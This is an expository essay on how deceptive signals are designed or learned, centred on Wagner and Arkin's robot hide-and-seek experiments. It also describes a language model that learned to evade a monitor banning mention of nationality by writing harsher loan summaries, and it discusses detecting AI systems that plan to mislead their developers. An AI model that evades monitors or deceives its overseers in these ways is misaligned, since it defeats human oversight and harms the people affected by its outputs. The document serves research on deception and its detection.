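# Where deceptive signals come from: given by a designer or learned from experience

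## What does it take to deceive, and which parts can be given or learned?

Deception occurs wherever one agent can gain by misleading another. Some insects look like the twigs or moss they sit on, poker players bluff, and engineers have built robots that lay false trails for their pursuers. Every deceiver needs a false signal to send. In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), the roboticists Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin described a robot that hid from a pursuer and chose a signal to mislead it. Their program searched a finite set of such signals, which they said "could, potentially, be learned, or alternatively simply be given to the robot". They added that how a deceiver learns to act deceitfully "remains open".

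A designer can give an agent only the deceptive signals the designer thought of, and the signals an agent learns depend on what it happened to experience.

### A false trail and the words for it

Wagner and Arkin define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, a definition they took from Bond and Robinson's 1988 paper on the evolution of deception. For example, a child playing hide-and-seek in the snow walks to the shed, steps backwards in her own footprints and hides behind the hedge. She is the *deceiver*, and the friend who looks for her is the *mark*. The footprints to the shed are a *signal*, an act or feature that affects another agent's behaviour and exists because it has that effect, whether through design, selection or learning. A *cue* informs others by accident. If the child had walked straight to the hedge, her prints would have been a cue. The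 false trail works only because seekers are used to following such cues.

The *channel* is the medium that carries the signal, which is marks in the snow in this example but could be light, sound or text in others. The *signal set*, or repertoire, is all the false signals a deceiver can choose from. If the child could also throw a snowball at the shed door or hang her scarf on its handle, her set would contain three signals.

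Wagner and Arkin find five steps in the definition. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, and the mark receives it, interprets it, and acts differently as a result. They apply these steps to a camouflaged grasshopper. Its colour and shape transmit "rock and moss", and a predator concludes that there is no grasshopper and does not attack. The grasshopper doesn't need to know or want anything at any step. Wagner and Arkin preferred this broad definition to a game-theoretic one, in which a deceiver chooses actions to manipulate beliefs, because the latter fits poorly with the passive and unintentional deceptions that biologists describe.

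Because a deceptive signal only has to tend to benefit its maker, a false trail that fails once is still a deception, but an error that brings its maker no advantage doesn't qualify. For a machine, "benefit" has to mean something like a higher score on the payoff its designers or training supplied.

Camouflage may not always create a false belief. A bird that overlooks a grasshopper on moss may believe that the spot holds only moss, or it may have no belief about the spot at all. The survey of definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists as disputed whether deception must create false beliefs or can also consist in preventing true ones. The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed a definition in 1986 that avoids this question, and *Everybody Lies* (Šekrst, 2022) applies it to plants, fungi and bacteria as well as animals. Under this definition, deception occurs when one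 organism registers something from another and acts as would be appropriate if it had its normal meaning, but this time it does not, and the sender benefits. An observer can check these conditions from behaviour and circumstances without settling what the bird believes.

Other researchers want intention in the definition. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically attempts to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. This excludes the stick insect, whose body fools predators whatever the insect does, and the opossum that plays dead by instinct. It may also exclude a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden, if it has merely learned that whining gets it outside. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its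 owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably not keeping track of what the owner believes.

They have good reason to use the narrower term, since they want to detect AI systems that plan to mislead their developers, and a detector that works well on reflexive deception might miss planned deception, or the reverse. But the narrower term requires a researcher to establish what a system believes and aims at, which they consider difficult at best and possibly underdetermined for current language models. It would also exclude most evolved signals, and many learned ones, before anyone could compare them with planned ones.

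*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its effects and does not require intention. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby brings the sender an actual or potential gain. This is close to Bond and Robinson's definition but slightly narrower, because it requires the sender to have a belief, and a stick insect probably has none about twigs. Bond and Robinson's definition better fits a comparison that runs from insects to language models, so "deception" has their meaning from here on.

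### Five parts, each with its own origin

A deception has at least five parts, and a designer can supply some of them while the agent learns others from experience.

The *occasion* is when to deceive. Wagner and Arkin derived two conditions for this from the definition. The interests of deceiver and mark must conflict, since otherwise a true communication would serve both, and the deceiver's outcome must depend on what the mark does. The *channel* must be one that the mark can sense; as they point out, colour camouflage will not fool a robot that relies on infrared. The third part is the *signal set*, the fourth is a *prediction* of what the mark will infer from a given signal, and the last is the *choice* of one signal to send. Simple deceivers can do without some of these. The stick insect has one signal, which it sends all the time, so it makes no prediction and no choice.

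| Part | Given | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | A rule permits deception only when interests conflict and the deceiver depends on the mark | After attacks by a rival, a primate comes to mate only where the rival cannot see |
| Channel | A designer builds a robot that can leave tracks but has no loudspeaker | A hider finds out that its pursuer has a microphone, and uses sound |
| Signal set | A programmer writes a list of diversions | A dog discovers that limping gets it petted |
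| Prediction | A programmer enters the probability that a seeker follows tracks | The agent counts how often seekers follow them |
| Choice | A fixed rule picks the signal whose predicted effect is closest to the one wanted | Reward strengthens whichever signal has paid off before |

Most real systems combine given and learned parts. Wagner and Arkin gave the hiding robot in their simulated game of hide-and-seek a list of diversions and a rule for choosing among them, but the robot found out which sensors its pursuer had by asking it. In a later experiment with physical robots, they let the hider learn its signals but kept the rule for choosing among them.

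*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which the use of deception evolved but the deceptive strategy itself was designed, a mixture that the word "evolution" can easily hide. A population of 100 agents played a game in which some contributed to a common pool, representing shared knowledge, and every participant drew an equal share. Agents tended to imitate strategies that earned more than their own, and occasionally switched at random. Deceivers took the share, contributed nothing, and passed themselves off as contributors. The researchers wrote this strategy themselves and fixed the deceiver's communicative skill at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the strategy could spread or die out, the simulation is informative about when deception is advantageous, but no agent in it invented a false signal.

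Smith and colleagues discuss a system, trained by Farquhar and colleagues, with nearly the opposite mixture of given and learned parts. One copy of a language model summarised loan applications, and a second copy read each summary and made the decision. The designers deliberately biased the training data so that favouring certain nationalities earned reward, while a monitor penalised any summary that explicitly mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decision. The designers supplied the channel, since the summary was the model's only way to influence the decision, and training by reward produced the signals. It is unclear whether the model predicts anything about its reader. Smith and colleagues think it may simply have acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some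 nationalities, and they consider this more likely because the training task was so narrow.

*Detecting Animal Deception* (Courtland, 2015) explains, with examples, Mitchell's older and influential classification of animal deception into four levels. At the first level, the deceptive feature stays the same for the animal's whole life, as with butterfly wingtips that look like a predator's head. At the second, an anglerfish moves its worm-like lure only when prey is present, which it does not have to learn to do. At the third, an animal repeats an act because it has worked before, as the limping dog does. At the fourth, the deceiver considers its target's state of mind when planning and revises the plan as the target reacts.

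Each rung of this ladder changes a different part. The anglerfish has an occasion for its signal, which the butterfly lacks, the dog has learned its signal, and the planner predicts how its mark will respond. A machine need not acquire these parts in that order. Wagner and Arkin's robot calculated what its pursuer would infer from each diversion, which puts it near the top of the ladder, but it had no part in inventing those diversions, just as the butterfly had no part in designing its wings.

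### Ways to acquire a signal set

There are five main routes to a repertoire, and an agent can combine them.

- **Written by a designer.** Someone decides in advance which false signals the agent may send and puts them into its program.
- **Evolved.** Variants that mislead more successfully leave more descendants, so the signal improves over generations even if no individual ever learns anything. The same process can run on robots or programs if an experimenter supplies the selection.
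- **Found by trial and error.** The agent tries actions and repeats those that bring reward. It need not represent the mark as having beliefs at all.
- **Copied from examples.** The agent imitates deceptive behaviour that others have produced. Chen and colleagues list imitation of training data among the sources of deception in AI systems, alongside rewards that fail to capture what the designers wanted.
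- **Computed from a model of the mark.** An agent that knows what the mark can sense and how it draws conclusions can work out a false signal that it has never sent or seen.

Observers can often make a fair guess at whether an animal's deceptive act is innate or learned. Courtland's rule of thumb is that an act is probably an adaptation if every member of a species performs it in the same way, and probably came from trial and error if an individual takes months or years to adopt it. Smith and colleagues note that this biological distinction has no obvious counterpart in language models, because the stages of their training are not clearly divided into innate and learned. One could call all their behaviour reflexive, or all of it learned. It is more workable to distinguish what a designer specifies directly, such as an instruction to tell a particular lie, from what the model picks up from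 examples or reward, although this distinction is also less clear when the designer writes the examples.

### Measuring reliability and scope

We can compare the routes by reliability and scope. *Reliability* is how often a signal, once sent, produces the false belief or the action that the deceiver wants. Experimenters usually count actions because beliefs are hard to observe. *Scope* is the range of situations and marks for which the deceiver has a signal that works.

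A false signal's reliability can't be judged from its success rate without a baseline. In Wagner and Arkin's game, the hider chose one of three corridors and the seeker could search only one, so a seeker choosing at random would miss about 66% of the time. A false signal with a 66% success rate would therefore have no effect. Suppose instead that a signal succeeds in 80% of trials. The seeker then finds the hider in 20% of trials, compared with 33% by chance, so the signal has prevented about two in five of the discoveries that would otherwise have happened, which is a real effect but much smaller than 80% suggests.

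The mark matters as much as the baseline when interpreting a success rate. Wagner and Arkin warn that a high rate may only show that the mark was weak. As precautions, they used several types of seeker, so that no single trick could dominate, and allowed no learning between encounters. Their figures therefore describe first meetings, and a signal that works nine times in ten on a new mark might do far worse on one it has already fooled.

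To measure scope, an experimenter lists the combinations of situation and mark that the deceiver could face, then counts those in which at least one signal beats the baseline by an agreed margin. In the same game, the seekers came in eight types, one for each combination of vision, hearing and infrared sensing, including a type with no sensors. With three hiding places, that makes 24 combinations. If we assume, for simplicity, that a signal works on any seeker able to sense it, a hider that can only lay tracks to the centre corridor can deceive the four types of seeker that can see when it hides on the left or the right. That covers 8 of the 24 combinations. A hider that can place tracks, noise or heat in any corridor covers 21, because the seeker without sensors can't sense any signal in the other three.

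Scope depends on the list of marks, and a fair list should give more weight to those the deceiver is likely to meet. An average success rate can also conflate the two quantities. One repertoire might always fool half of all seekers and never fool the rest, while another fools every seeker half the time. Both would score 50%, but the first needs new signals for the seekers it misses, and the second needs better versions of the signals it has.

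## How does a robot choose from a list of false signals it was given?

In Wagner and Arkin's running example, the hiding robot works at a military base that is about to be overrun, and the seeker is an enemy soldier. The robot must choose one of the three corridors to hide in and a false signal (heat, sound or visible tracks) to place in any of them. Their program checks whether the situation calls for deception, works out what the soldier would have to believe for the robot to stay hidden, and searches the list for the signal that would bring him closest to believing it.

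### The outcome matrix

All of these steps operate on an *outcome matrix*, a table of what each agent gains or loses for every combination of their actions. Game theorists use the same table under the name "normal-form game". Wagner and Arkin took it from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that explains how people treat each other by the pattern of rewards and costs they face. In simulated hide-and-seek, the seeker receives these payoffs:

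| | Hider is left | Hider is centre | Hider is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker searches left | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Seeker searches centre | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Seeker searches right | −10 | −10 | +10 |

The hider's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed. The size of 10 is arbitrary.

A robot outside the laboratory would have to fill in such a table for itself. *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction* (Wagner, 2009) describes a method for doing this. The robot keeps a model of each partner, which contains features for recognising the partner, the partner's possible actions, and the payoffs the partner attaches to them. After every encounter, it corrects whatever it predicted wrongly. Before the robot has met anyone, its only partner model is a copy of its model of itself, so it starts by assuming that strangers are like itself. The resulting table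 is only as accurate as these models. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the researchers supplied the seeker's actions and payoffs, so the robot didn't have to estimate them.

### When deception is worth trying

The program permits deception if the deceiver depends on the mark and their interests conflict. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, show how to calculate both conditions from a matrix in which each agent has two actions. For each agent, one first finds three differences in payoff:

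- B, the average difference that the agent's own choice makes to its payoff
- P, the average difference that the partner's choice makes to it
- J, the difference that depends on the combination of choices, such as whether they match

Dependence is the share of the variation that the partner has a hand in:

α = (P² + J²) / (B² + P² + J²)

It runs from 0, where the partner's choice is irrelevant, to 1. The second measure, correspondence, compares the two agents, here numbered 1 and 2:

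β = 2(B₁P₂ + B₂P₁ + J₁J₂) / (B₁² + P₁² + J₁² + B₂² + P₂² + J₂²)

It runs from −1, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, to +1, where they want the same thing.

In Wagner and Arkin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players get 8 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 12. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 4 whatever the other does, so B is −4. A partner's cooperation raises it by 8, so P is 8, and J is 0. Dependence is therefore 64/80, or 0.8, and correspondence is −128/160, or −0.8. The program requires dependence above one threshold and correspondence below another, which the designer sets for each application. Wagner and Arkin used 0.49 and −0.33, so the prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. A two-corridor game of hide-and-seek has the most extreme values, a dependence of 1 and a correspondence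 of −1, because each player's payoff depends only on whether their choices match.

Wagner and Arkin ran the test on five well-known games to see whether its results matched intuition about when people deceive. The prisoner's dilemma and a purely competitive game passed, while a cooperative game and a trust game failed. The competitive game passed narrowly, with a dependence of 0.5 against the threshold of 0.49. The fifth game was Chicken, in which each player chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Wagner and Arkin call it a borderline case that would warrant deception if the reward for the risky action were high enough. With the payoffs they list, however, Chicken has the same dependence and correspondence as the trust game, so it fails too. If the other payoffs stayed the same, the reward for the risky action would have to rise from 12 to about 134 for Chicken to pass. The comparison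 with human judgement is informal, and Wagner and Arkin say that confirming it would take psychological experiments.

They also measured what a robot gains by using the test. They filled 1,000 two-by-two matrices with random payoffs and had two simulated agents choose whichever action appeared to give them the highest payoff. In one condition, neither agent deceived the other. In the other two, when a matrix passed the test, the mark chose from a false matrix either every time or 80% of the time. Only 191 matrices passed, and the entire gain came from these, but the deceiver's average payoff across all 1,000 was still significantly higher in both deceptive conditions than in the condition without deception.

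This is evidence that deception can be valuable even if it is rarely appropriate, but the simulation contained no signals. The researchers set how often the mark would be fooled. The 19.1% figure describes random payoff tables and would change with the thresholds or the way the payoffs were drawn, so it isn't an estimate of how often a real robot would have reason to deceive.

Passing the test also does not guarantee that a deception will succeed. Georgia Tech's 2010 announcement of the work, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, lists the conditions as conflict and a benefit to the deceiver. Instead of benefit, the program checks a weaker condition, that the deceiver's payoff depends on what the mark does. Whether the deceiver can turn that to its advantage depends on its signals, so Wagner and Arkin call their conditions necessary but not sufficient.

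### From a wanted belief to a signal

Suppose the robot has randomly picked the left corridor. The seeker's true payoffs are then +10 for searching left and −10 for searching centre or right. The program finds the search that would hurt the hider most, here left, and subtracts a constant from the seeker's payoff for it, then adds a second constant to the payoffs for the other searches. The experiment set both constants to 20, so the seeker's payoffs become −10 for left and +10 for centre and right. Wagner and Arkin call the result the *induced matrix*, which represents the situation as the deceiver wants the mark to see it.

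The program next predicts what each signal on the list would make the seeker believe. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, in which the hider's position affects where its heat, sound and tracks appear. The program can then work backwards from these cues to the hider's probable position. In Wagner and Arkin's worked example, heat, sound and tracks all point right, and the network gives a probability of 0.931 that the hider is on the right and 0.0345 for each of the other corridors.

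Those figures are what one gets if each cue is three times as likely to appear in the hider's corridor as in either of the others. Three such cues multiply to odds of 27 to 1 to 1, and 27/29 is 0.931. The same assumption gives the beliefs of a seeker that can sense only one or two of the cues. The program multiplies the payoffs by these probabilities, and adding up the results for each search gives the payoff that the seeker expects from it:

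| Cues sensed, all pointing right | Belief in right | Belief in each other corridor | Expected payoff, searching right | Expected payoff, searching left or centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| One | 0.600 | 0.200 | +2.0 | −6.0 |
| Two | 0.818 | 0.091 | +6.4 | −8.2 |
| Three | 0.931 | 0.0345 | +8.6 | −9.3 |

Without cues, the seeker has no reason to prefer any corridor. With all three cues, searching right looks worth 8.6, but the hider is on the left, so the seeker will actually lose 10 by searching there. A single cue is enough to make right look like the best choice, so the second and third cues don't change where the seeker goes if it always takes the option that looks best.

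The program repeats this prediction for every signal on the list and compares each result with the induced matrix. A simplified comparison uses only the seeker's three expected payoffs and measures distance as the square root of the summed squared differences. The target payoffs for left, centre and right are −10, +10 and +10. Cues pointing right produce −9.3, −9.3 and +8.6, a distance of 19.4 from the target. Cues pointing left, where the robot is, produce a distance of 33.1. Cues pointing to the centre are as close to the target as cues pointing right, so the program would lay the false trail to either the right or the centre.

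Even the best signal remains far from the target matrix because no belief about the hider's position could produce that matrix. The hider can only be in one corridor, so a seeker that becomes more confident the hider is on the right must become less confident it is in the centre, and the two searches can't both look worth +10. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that large constants will require a matrix that the available signals can't produce.

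They tried two ways of measuring closeness. The first compared the matrices cell by cell, which gave every difference equal weight, even those that would not change what the seeker did. They replaced it with one that compared the average payoff for each of the seeker's actions. This suits the purpose better because the hider gains from a belief only if it affects where the seeker goes. Their printed procedure differs slightly from their description. They describe a search for the closest signal, but the procedure accepts any signal whose effect is "approximately equal" to the target and overwrites the previous choice each time, so it would return the last acceptable signal, which may not be the best.

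### Simulated hide-and-seek

To test whether knowledge of the mark improves deception, Wagner and Arkin varied how much the hider knew about the seeker's sensors. Before each game, the hider could ask the seeker zero, one, two or three questions, such as whether it had an infrared sensor, and the seeker always answered honestly. A real enemy wouldn't do this, so the questions stood in for what a more capable robot might learn by observing its pursuer. The hider then chose a corridor at random, ran the algorithm, produced the signal and hid. The deception succeeded if the seeker searched the wrong corridor.

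Success rose from 78% with no questions to 95% with three. Against a seeker without sensors it was about 66%, the chance level. Seekers with one sensor were significantly easier to fool, but there was no significant difference between those with one sensor and those with two. This matches the table of expected payoffs, since one cue already decides the search. Wagner and Arkin also fitted a rising curve across the eight types of seeker and concluded that susceptibility generally increases with more sensors, but most of the evidence for that comes from the difference between no sensors and one.

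We can estimate the size of the improvement by assuming that all eight types of seeker are equally common, and that a seeker always follows a signal it can sense and otherwise searches at random. A hider that knows nothing about the seeker's sensors and sends one kind of signal will then reach half of its seekers and should succeed about 83% of the time, slightly more than the 78% reported. A hider that knows every sensor will reach seven of the eight types and should succeed about 96% of the time, so the reported 95% is close to the best that any method of choosing from this list could do. Under the same assumptions, the third question doesn't help, because a hider that has heard "no" twice will send the remaining signal whatever the answer.

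The improvement also depends on the hider not sending every false signal at once. If it could always place heat, sound and tracks together, as in the worked example, it would reach every seeker that has any sensor and would not need the questions.

Wagner and Arkin say they conducted thirty runs for each number of questions, and they give confidence intervals of 5, 5, 4 and 3 points either way. Those intervals are too narrow for thirty yes-or-no outcomes, which would give about 15 points either way at 78% and about 8 at 95%. Thirty outcomes also can't produce a rate of 78%, since 23 successes make 77% and 24 make 80%. Each run may have contained several games. Thirty runs against each of the eight types of seeker would make 240 games, which would give intervals of about 5 and 3 points at those rates, but Wagner and Arkin don't mention this in describing their procedure. With 240 games per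 condition, the difference between 78% and 95% is very unlikely to be chance, while with thirty it would be borderline.

### What the list and the experiment leave out

The induced matrix can specify any change in the seeker's payoffs, but the robot can only use the signals on its list. A corridor might look unattractive to a seeker who believes that it is mined, for example, or that the robot has already left the base. No signal on the list supports either belief, so the program can't produce it, however well it would work. To add a signal, the designer has to add it to both the list and the network, with probabilities for how seekers interpret it. Without those probabilities, the program can't predict what the signal will do.

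A robot also can't deceive a mark through a sense the mark lacks, however well it chooses from the list. False tracks don't change a blind seeker's expected payoffs, which stay at −3.3 for each corridor. A hider that knows the seeker is blind can switch to sound or heat, but that knowledge would be useless if the list contained only tracks.

Hide-and-seek is also an easy test for the algorithm. The players' interests always conflict, so the algorithm never has to recognize a situation that doesn't call for deception. The corridors are interchangeable, so a very simple rule would work as well: the hider picks a signal that the seeker can sense and points it at a corridor where the hider isn't. The experiment can't show whether the matrices and the comparison of distances add anything to that rule, because Wagner and Arkin didn't compare their algorithm with another. They argue that in a field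 without established measures, beating a control algorithm might only show that the control was weak. This is a fair objection to claims about how good the algorithm is in general, but a hider that followed the simple rule, or chose from the list at random, would still have shown how much of the success came from the signals themselves. The condition without questions is only a partial substitute, because it removes the hider's knowledge but keeps the rest of the algorithm.

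Wagner and Arkin ruled out learning between encounters to keep the experiment from becoming a comparison of machine-learning methods. This isolates the effect of what the hider knows beforehand. They recognize that a mark may come to distrust signals, and describe a regress in which the mark knows that mud trails can be faked, the deceiver knows that the mark knows, and so on. Their network avoids this regress by assuming that cues come from the hider's real position, so the results don't show how marks would respond if they learned or were suspicious from the start.

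Some of the missing comparisons appear in later work on spoken lies. In *Lies and Deception* (Wagner, 2016), a small humanoid robot looked at a playing card while a person guessed its colour. The robot then announced whether the guess was right, and the person could challenge the announcement. The robot was penalised if it was caught lying. People in orange uniforms challenged 80% of the time and people in green 20%, on a preset schedule. The robot played 24 rounds, six with each of four people. The person always guessed correctly, so that the robot had a reason to lie in every round.

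A control version of the robot assumed that everyone had an even chance of challenging it. It lied every time and scored −240 points. When the robot instead learned about each person separately, it lied to frequent challengers half the time and scored −220. When it also learned to associate uniform colour with the risk of being challenged, it lied to frequent challengers only 25% of the time and scored −160. In both learning conditions, it still lied to rare challengers 92% of the time.

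These comparisons support the idea that a model of the mark helps a deceiver, this time over repeated rounds and against a control. The robot learned when to lie and to whom, but the rules of the game had already given it the false statement as one of its two options. Wagner leaves open how a robot would discover that it can lie, though he suggests that it might watch someone else lie and add the possibility to its own model of the game.

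## What happened when the same robots learned their signals?

In the simulated game, a programmer supplied the false signals and the probabilities linking them to each corridor. Wagner and Arkin then built a physical version in which the hider had to learn what its signals meant. They used two Rovios, small wheeled robots with a webcam on an extendable neck, to test how well the method worked with imperfect sensors and driving.

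### Ten trips to each hiding place

The hider could again choose between left, centre and right. A blue, a red and a green marker stood along the pathways, and the hider often knocked some of them over as it drove past. In a learning phase, it drove to each place 10 times and recorded which markers fell. The seeker made its own 30 trips separately. Their tables, converted from probabilities to counts out of 10, were:

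| Destination | Blue falls: hider / seeker | Red falls: hider / seeker | Green falls: hider / seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 / 7 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Centre | 0 / 0 | 10 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| Right | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

A fallen blue marker therefore suggests that the hider went left, a fallen red marker alone suggests the centre, and if no marker has fallen, the hider probably went right.

In the trials that followed, the hider picked a hiding place at random and used the same selection algorithm as in the simulation to choose a pattern that pointed somewhere else. To produce the pattern, it drove towards the false location until it passed the markers, then turned towards its real hiding place, ideally without touching any more of them. The seeker used its camera to see which markers were still standing, looked up the pattern in its own table, and searched the most likely place.

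### From fallen markers to a belief

Suppose only the red marker is down. On a trip to the left, the hider leaves blue standing with probability 0.2, knocks red down with probability 0.5 and leaves green standing with probability 1. If the markers fall independently, as they do in Wagner and Arkin's network, this pattern has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. The same calculation gives 1 for the centre and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 for the right. If the three places were equally likely at first, dividing each number by the sum of the three gives the belief that the pattern should produce: 0.09 for left, 0.85 for centre and 0.06 for right.

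Wagner and Arkin give 0.06, 0.94 and 0 as what the hider expects, but those figures follow from the seeker's counts. Another manuscript version has the same numbers, so this isn't a misprint in one copy. Either the example is a mistake or the hider somehow had the seeker's table, which the procedure they describe doesn't give it.

The conclusion is the same either way, because both tables point to the centre. But the printed figures hide a difficulty for any deceiver that learns this way. The hider has to predict the seeker's beliefs from its own trips, and the seeker forms those beliefs from other trips. The gap is larger for some of the other patterns:

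| Markers down | Hider's table: left, centre, right | Seeker's table: left, centre, right |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 0.09, 0.85, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.94, 0 |
| Blue only | 0.85, 0, 0.15 | 1, 0, 0 |
| None | 0.13, 0, 0.87 | 0.18, 0.30, 0.53 |
| Red and green | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue and green | 0, 0, 1 | Impossible |

A hider in the centre that wants to appear to be on the right leaves every marker standing. Its own trips to the centre always knocked the red marker down, so it predicts that the seeker will rule out the centre completely. But the seeker knocked red down on only half of its trips there, so it still gives the centre a probability of 0.30. The false trail has barely lowered that probability from the 0.33 it would have been without any signal.

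The mistake does not harm the hider in this experiment, because the seeker searches only once and always picks the place it thinks most likely, which is still the one on the right. The mistake would matter if the seeker could search twice, because it would search the centre next. It would also matter if the seeker searched each place with a probability equal to its belief that the hider was there. The hider would then expect never to be found but would be found 30% of the time.

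Much of the disagreement may come from the small number of trips. An estimate of 0.8 from 10 trips has a standard error of about 0.13, so a true rate of 0.6 or 0.95 would not be surprising. The zeros are a bigger problem, because a robot that knocks a marker down on a quarter of its trips still has about a 6% chance of missing it 10 times in a row and recording the event as impossible. This is how the two tables can each give a single location a probability of 1 for the red-and-green pattern, but not the same location. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary fall and one imaginary miss to every count. With that correction, the centre is the most likely location in both tables, with a probability of 0.61 for the hider and 0.76 for the seeker.

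The two robots may also have driven differently. On trips to the centre, the hider knocked red down 10 times out of 10 and the seeker 5 out of 10. If their true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time. But the table contains nine such comparisons, so one unusual result is weak evidence. If the difference was real, more trips by the hider would not have removed it. The hider would have needed to watch the seeker drive, or to watch how the seeker reacted to different patterns.

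Assuming independence also adds some error. Drifting to one side might make a robot both miss the blue marker and hit the red one. The hider's counts for the left are compatible with "only red down" on zero to two of the 10 trips, so with the other figures unchanged, the belief in left could be anywhere from 0 to 0.16. Counting whole patterns would avoid the assumption, but with eight possible patterns and 10 trips to each place, most counts would be very small.

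Neither robot revised its table during the trials, so a mismatch at the start lasted to the end. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) analyses a theoretical model in which robots revise their beliefs. Each robot has private information, starts with its own beliefs about what the others know, and updates those beliefs over several stages. In the model, this learning can greatly reduce the effect of mismatched starting beliefs, but it helps less when the possibilities a robot must tell apart are similar.

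### Fifteen successes in twenty trials

The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. The hider produced the wrong pattern in seven trials, including all five failures. In two of the failures, it tried to knock down the red marker to suggest the centre but missed every marker. With no markers down, the seeker's table directs it to the right, so the hider was presumably hiding there. In the other three, the hider accidentally knocked over a marker that gave away its real location. In the remaining two trials with wrong patterns, the deception still worked by luck.

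The experiment shows that real robots can carry out the method, but the overall success rate of 75%, or 15 of 20 trials, doesn't show that they do better than chance. A seeker that ignored the markers and chose at random would miss at least 15 times in 20 with probability 0.30. The hider would have needed 18 successes to make chance an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. Twenty trials are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since 15 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

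In all 13 trials where the hider produced the right pattern, the seeker went to the wrong place, which a random seeker would do only about 0.5% of the time. This was largely to be expected, because the seeker always follows its table, which points to the same place as the hider's for the three basic patterns (blue down, red down, nothing down). Once the right markers were down, the deception could fail only if the camera misread them or the seeker went astray. In the seven trials where the hider produced a wrong pattern, the seeker found it five times (71%), compared with the 33% expected from random search, so a botched false trail seems to have been worse than no trail.

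The signals were therefore reliable once sent, but the hider had trouble sending them, and its learning had not prepared it for this. If false trips had knocked markers down at the same rates as honest ones, and the final turn had touched nothing, the two tables imply that about 94% of the deceptions would have succeeded. Five or more failures in 20 would then have a probability below 1%. The clearest example is the red marker, which the hider had knocked down on all 10 practice trips to the centre but missed at least twice when pretending to go there. A false trip includes a change of course that an honest trip doesn't, and the hider never practised one. Rehearsing each false trip ten times would have let it estimate how often it could produce each signal and avoid the ones it often got wrong.

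An honest hider and a hand-written rule would also be sensible baselines, alongside random search. A hider that drove honestly to its hiding place would leave a true trail, and the two tables suggest that this seeker would find it about 87% of the time. Escaping in 15 trials out of 20 is a large improvement on that. But a hider that could steer around all the markers and never hid on the right would always escape this seeker, because the seeker takes undisturbed markers to mean "right". A programmer could write that rule without any learning phase. Wagner and Arkin tested neither baseline, so the experiment can't show how much the learned table contributed.

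### Learning what a pattern means and learning to fake it

Wagner said in Georgia Tech's announcement that the experiments "demonstrated the learning and use of deception signals". The paper concludes more cautiously that "learned communications can be used as deceptive signals by a robot". The hider learned what pattern of fallen markers an honest trip to each place left behind. At that stage the markers were only cues. They became signals when the hider drove towards a place in order to leave that place's pattern, which the researchers had instructed it to do.

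The researchers supplied most of the other parts too, leaving the hider to learn nine probabilities. They created the channel by placing the markers where the robots would hit them. They also gave the hider the three possible hiding places, the payoffs, the network structure, and the assumption that the seeker would interpret markers in the same way.

These probabilities are still useful because a designer writing the list by hand might assume that a trip to the left knocks down only the blue marker. The hider's counts show that red also falls on half of those trips, and that blue and red together are still strong evidence of a trip to the left. From these counts, the hider can calculate that an extra fallen red marker will not spoil its signal. It could also adapt to moved markers or new wheels by repeating the 30 trips.

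But the open question in Wagner and Arkin's paper was how a deceiver learns to act deceitfully, and estimating probabilities answers only part of it. A hider that started without the researchers' instruction would also have to discover that:

- the seeker pays attention to the markers
- it can leave a place's pattern without hiding there
- doing so makes the seeker search somewhere else

Nothing in the learning phase could have led the hider to these discoveries. The seeker took no part in the hider's practice trips, so the hider never saw how a pattern affected anyone. The successes and failures in the 20 trials didn't change its later behaviour either. An agent that learns from reward does get feedback on whether its signals work.

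Wagner's later work with the card-guessing robot suggests that the second discovery may not need learning. Before the experiment with challenges, he ran a simpler one in which the robot only announced the card's colour. When the game was competitive and the robot sought the highest score for itself, it lied every time the person guessed correctly and never when the person was wrong. When it put the person's score first, it did the reverse. The robot chose whichever announcement had the better payoff, and Wagner concludes that lying can emerge without an explicit concept of lying.

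The same could happen with the markers if the programmers let the hider choose its route and its hiding place separately. A program that compared the expected payoff of every combination would find, without a rule for misleading the seeker, that driving towards the centre and hiding on the left was better than driving straight to the left. It would still need a model of how the seeker interprets the markers, and a designer would have to include routes that pass one place and end at another. The actions a designer makes available can therefore determine in advance whether an agent is able to discover a deception.

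### What the researchers did next

Wagner and Arkin's later projects did not extend the marker experiment in this direction. Arkin's *Robots that Need to Mislead* (2012) describes two projects that took their deceptive strategies from animals, one from squirrels guarding food and the other from birds that gang up on predators. He also writes that sustaining a deception beyond a single encounter will require much more sophisticated models of the target.

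Jaeeun Shim and Arkin came closer to a general way of producing false signals in *The Benefits of Robot Deception in Search and Rescue* (2015). Their algorithm starts from the action the robot would honestly take and derives deceptive versions of it, either by omission, which withholds true information, or by commission, which supplies false information. With the markers, omission would mean slipping past without touching any, and commission would mean knocking down the ones that point elsewhere. A designer no longer has to list every false signal, but the two ways of altering an honest action still come from psychology, not from the robot's experience. To choose among deceptive actions, Shim and Arkin use case-based reasoning, in which a program draws on similar past cases, because the best choice varies between domains and users.

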